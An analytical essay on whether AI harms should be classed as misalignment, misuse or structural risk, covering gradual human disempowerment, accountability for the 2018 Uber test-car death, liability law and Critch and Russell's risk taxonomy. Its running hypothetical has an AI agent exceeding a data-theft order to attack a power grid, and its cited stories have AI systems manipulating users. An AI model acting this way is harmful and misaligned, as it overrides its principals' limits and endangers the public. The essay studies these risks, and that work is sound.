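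In her example, one requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a lorry to reach the correct lane meets the first requirement but fails the second.

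Khlaaf argues that AI developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by treating a system that does what they intended as safe. She wants a risk assessment for every system, however good the intentions behind it. She also wants developers to state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. She thinks nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without such a statement, because the model has too many possible uses.

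Khlaaf is right that defining misalignment by the developer's intent has a weakness. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, and some of them stop seeing their friends. The chatbot is doing what the company intended, so by that definition it isn't misaligned. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, like DeepMind, don't treat an aligned system as automatically safe. Khlaaf's criticism therefore applies best to people who use "aligned" as if it meant "safe", as the European Parliament apparently did.

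In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an AI Now Institute paper, Khlaaf and West (2025) discuss who decides how much risk is acceptable. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and that society's decision-makers should choose how much of it to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Politicians and the public can debate a figure like that.

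Governments haven't agreed on a comparable figure for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own thresholds instead, which they justify by citing existential risk and an arms race with China. Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism". Technologists borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) from older fields, but use them for weaker checks. Khlaaf and West mainly worry that the armed forces could adopt unreliable AI that would fail the standards for other military systems.

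Part of this charge is easy to confirm. Google, for example, chooses the capability levels at which its own safeguards become compulsory. It's much harder to show that alignment language gave developers this power. Khlaaf and West themselves say companies stepped in because governments hadn't set thresholds. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else does, whatever they call the risk, so a legislature that worried only about criminals would still have to ask them what a model could help a criminal do.

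People who warn about existential risk have gained influence over regulation, but they aren't always developers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Yoshua Bengio, a university computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's Code of Practice in October 2024. A good test of the charge would be whether companies wrote more of the definitions and thresholds in rules on misalignment than in rules on misuse.

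### Calls for a halt, and the defective-product reply

Some of the strongest users of alignment language want AI development to stop, which would be odd if people used that language to protect developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, as Roytburg and Miller summarise him, that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. DAIR wrote its 2023 statement in response to a milder demand. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio was among more than 2,000 people who had signed the letter.

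These campaigns are good evidence against any general claim about motive, but weaker evidence about effects, because a sincere opponent of AI companies can still make their products sound more impressive than they are. DAIR complained that the letter exaggerated the power of AI and ignored existing harms such as the exploitation of workers. Signing the letter also didn't always reflect a lasting wish to hold back, since Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company later that year.

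Another reply is that a misaligned model is a defective product, and people usually blame the manufacturer for a defect, as they would if a car sped up when the driver braked. Shah and colleagues say misalignment begins in training, much like a fault introduced in the factory. The blackout could be described as "the agent went rogue" or as "the company sold an agent that attacks power grids", and the second is clearly an accusation against the company. DAIR rejects talk of powerful digital minds but also wants builders to be held responsible for what their products do.

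Described this way, misalignment may be the label that places responsibility most directly on the developer. Misuse places it first on the customer who ordered the theft, and structural risk places it on a whole industry.

The reply works only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as a defect. A product can be dangerous even though it is exactly what its maker intended, like the chatbot for lonely people, and a law that covered only departures from the developer's intent would not apply to it. A developer might also argue that nobody could have found the fault in advance, because people understand so little about what models learn. Krueger answered that not predicting a particular failure is no excuse when the general danger was obvious. A court might be more forgiving, and might not treat a model as a product at all.

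Even a successful claim against one developer would leave Krueger's other worry, the incentives that push every developer to be less careful.

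## The case for blaming incentives and institutions

People who prefer a structural diagnosis start from those incentives. They accept that AI systems misbehave and that criminals misuse them, but they think a society that deals only with the system and the criminal will keep having similar disasters, because it hasn't changed what made them likely.

### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that because the misuse and accident labels identify only the last step before a harm, policy tends to address only that step, with measures such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty.

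In the hypothetical blackout, the last steps were the customer's order and the agent's attack. Someone could also have intervened earlier, when the developer cut its testing or when the grid operator adopted AI. A policy aimed only at the customer and the agent misses these earlier chances to prevent the blackout.

This is a claim about people's habits, since an investigator can call an event an accident and still trace its causes back to a company's board. This part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is plausible but unproven, because they don't survey AI policies to show that lawmakers usually stop at the last step before the harm.

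Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe harms that could occur without misuse or malfunction. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. AI might let one country track missiles and submarines that its rival had thought were safe. In a crisis, the rival would be under pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Any war that followed might not involve AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

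### Changing one agent

The test of imagining that one agent behaves differently also suggests a remedy. If the risk would fall a lot, it makes sense to change that agent's behavior. If the risk would barely fall, many agents have to change together, which takes either coordination between them or regulation and legal liability that each knows will also bind its competitors.

Their avalanche comparison illustrates the same point. Keeping one skier at home does little to protect the village below a steep slope, because the next skier might well set off the avalanche. In one respect, though, the comparison understates companies' responsibility. Nobody chose the angle of the slope, but AI developers help create the competition they face and can lobby for or against rules that would ease it.

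The railways before the First World War are a harder case, because historians still debate how much they mattered. If the timetables allowed only full mobilisation or none, a government that held back in 1914 would have risked facing mobilised neighbours unprepared, and every government would have been under the same pressure in the next crisis. If the war came mainly from a few governments' willingness to fight, a different decision in one capital might have prevented it, and the railways mattered much less. The example works well enough as an illustration, which is all Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for. It is weaker as evidence that a technology has actually done such damage while working as intended, because that depends on the disputed history.

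The result of the test also depends on who counts as an agent. A legislature that can bind every developer in a country is arguably a single agent, and the risk might fall a lot if it acted. The test therefore makes sense only for the competitors, not for whoever sets the rules they compete under.

That explains why Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the international problem is harder than the domestic one. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives, and the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. Nobody has that authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Every other country can take the same position, and then any one of them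 could give the rest an excuse to pursue these weapons.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much more ambitious version of the structural case in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. David Krueger, who had criticised the word "accident" two years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

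The economy, culture and the state currently serve people's interests, if imperfectly, for two reasons. People can control them explicitly, in ways such as voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human participation to function, so they have to keep people at least somewhat satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken both this control and this dependence as it replaced human labour and thought. If people lost influence in one area, they would also lose it in others, because economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and cultural changes alter how people vote and spend.

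David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, explained the political part of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. Once machines do the work and the fighting, a government loses much of its reason to treat its citizens well. Millions of unemployed people would also have time to protest, and a state that tolerated this might fall behind one that restricted civil liberties. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge, then find that competition has left them no workable way to keep the promise.

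Gradual loss of control is a good example of what the structural category is for. Every AI system involved could be doing what its owner wants, so better alignment wouldn't obviously help. Restraint by one owner wouldn't help much either, since a company that kept people in its important jobs would lose business to companies that didn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It says prevention depends mostly on how society adopts AI and whether people without jobs can still meet their needs, which a developer's safety team can't do much about.

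### Whether aligned systems would warn people

An obvious objection, raised in the LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people with aligned AI would ask it for advice. Suppose that shareholders, board members and officials all have capable AI systems that do what each of them wants. Before adopting a new way of running a company or a country, they could ask whether they would lose power as a result, and choose something else if the answer was yes. They would only need to want to keep their own power, not to be wise or public-spirited.

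One co-author conceded that the paper hadn't directly addressed this and that solving alignment might be enough, but argued that a warning doesn't get anyone out of a race. Competition operates on many levels at once, and the outcome depends on how hard it is for the competitors to coordinate. Things may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people may see the danger clearly and keep racing anyway.

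Defenders of the paper also replied that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that a system aligned with a company or a ministry serves people only as well as that institution does, which may be less well than it appears. They added that an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to meet and decide won't survive against one that simulates the meeting in seconds. The sceptic answered that people could let AI run the organisation and still ask it who would end up in control.

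Another commenter pointed out that good advice may be useless unless nearly everyone takes it. If half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues. This extends the test of changing one agent, because the risk remains even when half the agents change.

The fullest criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It points out that people who lose their wages don't all lose their property. The machines' owners will receive the income, and they can also decide what culture to pay for. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and if alignment works, they will have truthful assistants telling them where they are heading. The notes argue that a group this small, whose members deal with one another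 repeatedly, could probably coordinate. The notes also give an estimate, described there as a guess, that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The dispute is largely about how many competitors there will be. The most convincing version of the scenario in the same notes has about 20 frontier companies, several rival geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting the models. It also requires AI that is mildly misaligned, though not power-hungry. Under these assumptions, according to the notes, the scenario is more convincing than expected.

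The claim that everybody would lose power is therefore the weak part of the case. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no decisive argument for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. He compared humans to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is better evidence that humans would lose influence than that they would be ruined, since by his account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer. The new wealth also went to other people rather than to machines.

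A more modest claim is that most people would lose influence to a small elite of owners and officials. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely accepts this, and notes that it could happen without the elite trying to seize power, if they just let markets and competition run. That would justify a structural category even if the elite kept their power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main actor and society as passive. In his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse and leave no room for people to notice, organise and push back. Beliefs about AI could change events before the technology does, much as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail. Duvenaud's account does include protest, though he expects governments to suppress it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image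 of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Anyone who blames a disaster on incentives should also explain why nobody managed to change them, and competition alone is a weak explanation.

### Who would get the money and the duties

A funder who accepted the structural view would fund different people. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, those who worry about misuse look for lessons from fields such as biotechnology, while those who worry about accidents turn to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, many of whom study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. But they also complained that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI, so money alone might not have produced the research.

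Justin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that researchers copy climate science by choosing AI capabilities likely to be both transformative and troublesome, tracking how they spread, and using the projections to look for vulnerabilities. He wants this work to start early because he thinks only people who understand structural risks well in advance can reduce them. He warns against repeating the mistake of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in the nineteenth century that Britain would run out of coal and so never considered what would happen if it kept burning it. Misuse and misalignment may likewise be the dangers everyone thinks of first, at the expense of structural risks.

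The story also weakens his proposal, because if Jevons could hardly have predicted climate change, a grant-funded historian may not foresee the equivalent for AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead for leaving most of this work until later, when the problem is easier to see and AI can help with it. Waiting is reasonable when a slow harm leaves people able to respond, but it is risky for gradual disempowerment because people slowly lose that ability.

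Funding this work needn't mean taking money from alignment. Duvenaud, who used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, says that ordinary research on loss of control is still massively underfunded. He thinks that how to keep a whole civilisation serving people is an even more neglected question, but also much harder to make progress on.

The structural label would also shift the main responsibility for preventing future harm from the developer, which has to fix its model under the misalignment label, to governments, which can set minimum standards for every developer at once. Where the competitors are states, international bodies would have that responsibility. Existing law gives governments and international bodies few ways to address structural harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a new international rule would need: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw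 the line, technical means of monitoring it, and the political means to punish whoever crosses it. They find some hope in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their caution that such agreements may hold only "for a while" was fair, since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

### Would a rival have caused the same blackout?

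Suppose the developer in the blackout had tested its model for weeks instead of days. A rival might still have caused much the same disaster, depending on what the rivals were doing. Some invented numbers can illustrate how much their behavior matters.

Suppose ten developers each release a model. A model with shortened tests has a 10 per cent chance of causing a blackout within a year, and a properly tested one has a 1 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one blackout is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), where each p is the chance that one developer's model causes a blackout.

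| Situation | Chance of a blackout | If this developer tests properly | If all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race: all ten cut their tests | 65% | 62% | 10% |
| A lapse: only this developer did | 18% | 10% | 10% |

In the race, a rule that binds all ten developers greatly reduces the risk, while one developer's care makes almost no difference. In the lapse, making the developer that lapsed behave like the others achieves as much as the rule would. Some cases fall in between. With three racing developers instead of ten, one developer's care reduces the risk from 27 to 20 per cent, which is well worth having, though a common rule would reduce it to 3 per cent.

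The developers' choices probably aren't independent, so one company's restraint could reduce the risk by more or less than the table shows. If a careful developer releases its model late and its customers move to careless rivals, the risk may hardly fall at all. But if the delay eases the pressure on other developers to rush, the risk could fall further.

An investigator could find out roughly which situation was real, starting with every developer's testing records for the same period. If most of the others had also cut testing from weeks to days, that points to a race, particularly if their staff discussed one another's release dates in internal messages. If the others had kept testing for weeks and stayed in business, the pressure was evidently bearable and only this developer gave in to it.

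The investigator would also have to give the rival models the same order to steal data, in a simulated network with a simulated grid, and see how many went on to attack the grid, because shortened tests at a rival don't prove that its model was dangerous. The developer's model should go through the full programme of tests that the developer skipped. If weeks of testing still didn't reveal the problem, cutting the tests didn't cause the blackout, and the race explains less than it seemed to. It would also help to know whether other companies would have accepted this customer and whether other grids were as exposed.

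Most of the evidence needed to show that a disaster was structural is outside the company that had it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash, for example, covers the pressures at one firm, so we can't learn from it whether rivals had switched off their brakes too. Competitors have little reason to hand over their test records voluntarily, so a government would probably need the power to inspect companies that hadn't had a disaster.

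## The worry that structural explanations leave no one accountable

If an investigator found that every developer had cut its tests, that could explain the blackout quite well, but people who lost money or relatives would still want to know who should be held responsible. Rohin Shah had this problem in mind when he told Krueger that "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault.

Shah was describing how a word sounds, but his remark reflects a more serious worry that a structural explanation might be correct and still leave nobody to hold responsible. Another commenter, Dagon, allowed for cases in which no single actor is negligent.

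People who say that "no one is accountable" may mean that nobody did anything wrong, that many people each did something slightly wrong, or that someone did something seriously wrong but outsiders can't tell who. A society needs new rules in the first case, a way to divide the blame in the second, and better investigators in the third.

### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that officials should answer as individuals for what they contributed, unless they had a good excuse, such as ignorance they couldn't have avoided. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had no control over what subordinates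 did. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who fought a policy the same as the one who designed it.

One excuse Thompson considered was "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is very close to the structural test of asking whether the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Thompson didn't think the excuse cleared an official of responsibility, and I see no reason why it should clear a company.

 

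The test shows where to intervene, not who deserves blame. In the hypothetical race between ten developers, proper testing by one would barely lower the risk. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all ten, but a poor defence for the developer whose agent disabled the grid. Even if two agents had attacked at the same moment, so that neither developer could have prevented the blackout alone, both would count as causes under the test that Porter and colleagues use.

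Competitive pressure may still reduce a developer's blame. A developer that would have gone bankrupt by testing for another month has a better excuse than one that would have lost a few customers. A company that lobbied against common standards has a weaker excuse.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models and was slow to believe reports of injuries. Nissenbaum listed three obstacles to accountability besides many hands: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

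Critics see much the same problem in talk of rogue AI as in blaming the computer, so structural explanations aren't the only ones that can obscure who is responsible. Nissenbaum didn't accept that complexity leaves nobody accountable. She wanted clear standards of care for people who write software, and liability for some of the harm it causes even without proof of carelessness.

### Young's case against blame, and Nussbaum's reply

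Iris Marion Young, another political philosopher, thought that searching for a culprit is often the wrong response to structural injustice. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a property developer is converting the building. Sandy struggles to find anywhere affordable within reach of her job, and then can't raise the deposit. The people she deals with mostly obey the law and treat her decently, but she may still become homeless.

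Young had several reasons for not blaming them. They follow rules that their society accepts, so they may have done nothing wrong. Blaming a few people also tends to clear everyone else, and those who feel accused often defend themselves rather than help to change anything. Young instead proposed that everyone whose actions help to sustain an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to work with others against it. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

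She thought the ordinary ideas of guilt and liability should still apply where someone has committed an identifiable wrong, so a developer that concealed dangerous test results couldn't use her theory as a defence.

In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young's theory lets people off indefinitely. Suppose that in January the directors of an AI company share a responsibility to press for common testing standards, and that they do nothing all year. The following January, they would still have that responsibility but no guilt for the year of inaction, and the same could happen every year. Nussbaum proposed that people who don't carry out a responsibility in the time available are guilty of that failure.

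Young's defenders can partly answer this worry by citing her own view that people can fairly criticise one another for doing too little. Criticism might be enough between neighbours, but a large company can usually carry on despite it.

Maeve McKeown offers a better reply in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) by separating cases that Young treats together. Sometimes nobody has the power to end a structural injustice, and then Young's account seems right. In other cases, powerful agents could change the situation but don't, or they keep it going because they benefit. McKeown thinks people can blame those agents. Under this approach, a customer who buys a chatbot subscription and a company that sets the pace of the AI race can be part of the same structure but have different responsibilities.

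Nussbaum's objection is convincing where a responsibility is definite enough for people to agree that someone has failed to meet it. "Test every new model for four weeks" is much harder to evade than "help to reform the AI industry", which has no deadline and which a director could always claim to be working on. Robin Zheng's *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018) suggests that one source of more definite responsibilities is the roles people already occupy, such as parent, teacher or employer. People have expectations of anyone in such a role, and can hold them to it.

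### The Uber test car

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a useful test of this worry because Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to illustrate a structural explanation, and we know who was later held accountable. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

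Public explanations of the crash first focused on the car's faulty perception. They then moved to its disabled brake, which a preliminary official report described that May (Fortune, 2018), and later to the pressure on the people who had disabled it.

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its findings, published nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, show that both explanations are partly right.

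The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its classification of her switched between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second at that point, in case of a false alarm or to let the driver take over. By then it was too late to avoid her. The software wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

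Perception was therefore part of the problem, but the car, a modified Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

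Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the one-second wait because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo both said that their systems were incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies. Matousek and Bort's news article *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* cited employees and documents saying that Uber turned off emergency braking partly because of a planned ride for its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. These accounts could both be true, since braking for false alarms would also have made his ride unpleasant, but the pressure to impress him is the less certain part of the explanation.

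After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Uber could therefore have made the car safer on its own. Some evidence also suggests that it was doing worse than its rivals. Business Insider reported that Uber's cars struggled to travel 13 miles between interventions by the driver, while in California Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles and General Motors more than 1,200. Companies may count interventions differently, and the figures don't show whether the rivals had disabled any brakes. Still, the case looks more like a lapse at one company than a race in which everyone was equally careless, even if being so far behind increased the pressure on Uber.

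### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, the unit had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. This was a serious omission because people are very bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that days before the crash, a manager called Robbie Miller emailed a safety warning to the head of the unit, other executives and lawyers.

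The investigators nevertheless named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing causes they listed were Uber's failures, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

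| Party | What the investigators found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She was looking at her phone | A conviction for endangerment and three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly and rarely checked on its drivers | A settlement with Herzberg's family, a suspension of testing in Arizona and no criminal charge |
| Arizona's transport department | It oversaw testing inadequately | Recommendations to the state |
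| The federal road safety regulator | It left safety assessments voluntary | Recommendations to the regulator |

The prosecutor's decision about Uber came before these findings. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Clearing the company removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert study of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

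Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Khosrowshahi admitted to staff that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

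The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Vasquez only partly fits this description. She had much less power than the people who designed her job, but she broke a clear rule against using a phone and could probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road.

In this case, investigators who asked about incentives and institutions could still identify who was responsible. An investigator who stopped at faulty perception would have found only a software problem and an inattentive driver. Those who looked further found decisions by identifiable people at Uber, such as removing the second driver and neglecting the camera recordings. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said the crash was not an accident, because it was predictable and avoidable. He criticised the driver, the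 pedestrian, the company and the federal regulator. His statement shows that explaining a disaster by its background does not require leniency towards the people involved.

It's harder to say whether someone guilty escaped prosecution. Polk may have concluded that Arizona law required more than a poor safety culture, or that the evidence didn't support a charge. Public reports had already described the disabled braking and Miller's email, but the NTSB didn't release its final conclusions until eight months after her letter. Nothing in the letter suggests that she cleared Uber because the problem seemed structural. The outcome does fit the worry in one respect, since the only person convicted was the one closest to the harm.

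Accident investigation and punishment also have different purposes. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. This probably helps investigators get honest answers, but people seeking compensation for a disaster may be unable to use the best explanation of it in court. They have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

### Liability without a guilty individual

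Lawmakers can reduce the problem of many hands by making a company answerable even if nobody can show which employee was at fault. The best-known method is strict liability, under which people harmed by a defective product or an unusually dangerous activity don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In the blackout, a claimant wouldn't need to discover which manager had shortened the tests, but would still need to show that the agent caused the damage and, under product law, that the model was a product with a defect.

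Enterprise liability holds that a business should bear the losses its activities typically cause. An American appeal court reasoned similarly in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship in dry dock, opened valves in the dock and caused serious damage. He wasn't doing his job, but the court made the government pay because the government could expect sailors coming and going to cause some harm. By the same reasoning, a company that hires people to watch a self-driving car for hours should expect some of them to stop watching, even if it forbids them to use their phones.

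Other rules attach duties to a role. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem and that he hadn't done so, not that he had done anything wrong himself. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. The case depended on a food and drug statute, so a legislature would have to pass a comparable one for AI.

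Britain changed its criminal law after a disaster in which many people were at fault. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one senior manager was guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can convict an organisation if the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty that caused a death. The findings about Uber's safety culture are the kind of evidence prosecutors need under this law. Uber might still have escaped conviction, since a gross breach is a high standard and the company's lawyers could have blamed Vasquez's phone use.

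These rules mostly work after a harm has happened, and their effect depends on what the company can lose. A settlement may be small compared with the value of reaching the market first. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, so the threat of having to pay for all of it would be a weak deterrent. Compulsory insurance would help with disasters of moderate size, but no insurer could cover the loss of a whole country's infrastructure.

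Courts have sometimes let people sue without knowing which company caused their injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over illness that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify the one responsible. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of it, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that its product hadn't injured her. This worked because the companies had sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ, and a developer that tested carefully would reasonably object to splitting damages with a careless rival by market share.

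Even this approach needs an injured person, a product and a group of companies to sue. Gradual disempowerment might involve none of them. Someone who loses a job to a cheaper AI system has usually suffered no legal wrong, and neither has a voter whose opinion matters a little less each year. When the competitors are governments, there may be no court that can compel them to appear.

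## Sorting risks by who is accountable or by what would prevent them

Some researchers would rather not choose between misalignment, misuse and structural risk. Anyone who files a case like the blackout under one of these headings is likely to neglect the remedies that go with the others. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead sorts risks by who was accountable for creating the AI and what they expected it to do. Other researchers record several features of each risk, or ask which measures would prevent it.

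### Five questions about the creators

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, thought that most research on society-wide harm from AI assumed a single misaligned system. They wanted a scheme that covered every case, so they borrowed from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a failure and keep dividing up the ways it could happen until they have covered them all. Critch and Russell think a scheme is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case without doing either.

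Their questions are about the people who created the AI, not its users. A person classifying a case goes down the list and stops at the first answer that gives a type.

| Question about the creators | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Next question |
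| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | Next question |
| Do they mainly act for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | State weaponisation |

Critch and Russell don't list misalignment as a type of risk. In one of their stories, an email assistant that learns from users' approval starts making people nervous about offending each other, because they then accept more of its suggestions. In another, a company's automated testing system learns to make users create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. An engineer might call both systems misaligned, since nobody designed the harmful behaviour. But Critch and Russell class the email assistant as worse than expected and the company behind the testing system as wilfully indifferent, because its employees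 complained and it kept putting off changes to a profitable strategy.

The two types also suggest different remedies. The email company needed a better way to measure whether people benefited, such as asking them how they felt about their email. The indifferent company needed outside pressure. Outside auditors did examine it in the story, but they found no conclusive evidence because the system was too opaque, and no law required the company to make it intelligible. Critch and Russell therefore want industry standards, continuing inspection, and AI systems that auditors can understand.

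Diffusion of responsibility resembles the problem of many hands. Critch and Russell's fictional example is a "production web" of automated companies, in industries such as construction and freight, that trade with one another until they no longer need people. The companies gradually use up farmland and drinking water, and by the time people agree that this is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them easily. There may be no single company that is responsible for preventing this or even able to notice it, so Critch and Russell want institutions that can monitor how AI systems interact across the economy.

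A real example is the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and US shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. But according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the official investigation traced the crash to one very large order in stock-index futures, followed by selling from high-frequency programs. Whether anyone was primarily responsible depends on how much weight an investigator gives to that order and how much to a market in which one order could do so much damage.

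### The blackout's many answers

The blackout is hard to classify because it's unclear who created the AI. The developer trained the model, but the customer used it to set up the agent that attacked the grid. If the customer is the creator, the type is "bigger than expected", because the customer only wanted a competitor's data and probably didn't expect a major impact on society. Criminal weaponisation is ruled out because the question about criminal intent comes later in the sequence and is never reached. If the grid operator's own AI helped to cause the blackout, there may be no unified creator, and the type would be diffusion of responsibility.

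If the developer is the creator, the type depends on whether it expected a substantial risk, because it didn't intend any harm and, as a frontier developer, presumably expected its models to have a major impact. If it did expect a substantial risk, the blackout is a case of wilful indifference; otherwise, the model was worse than expected.

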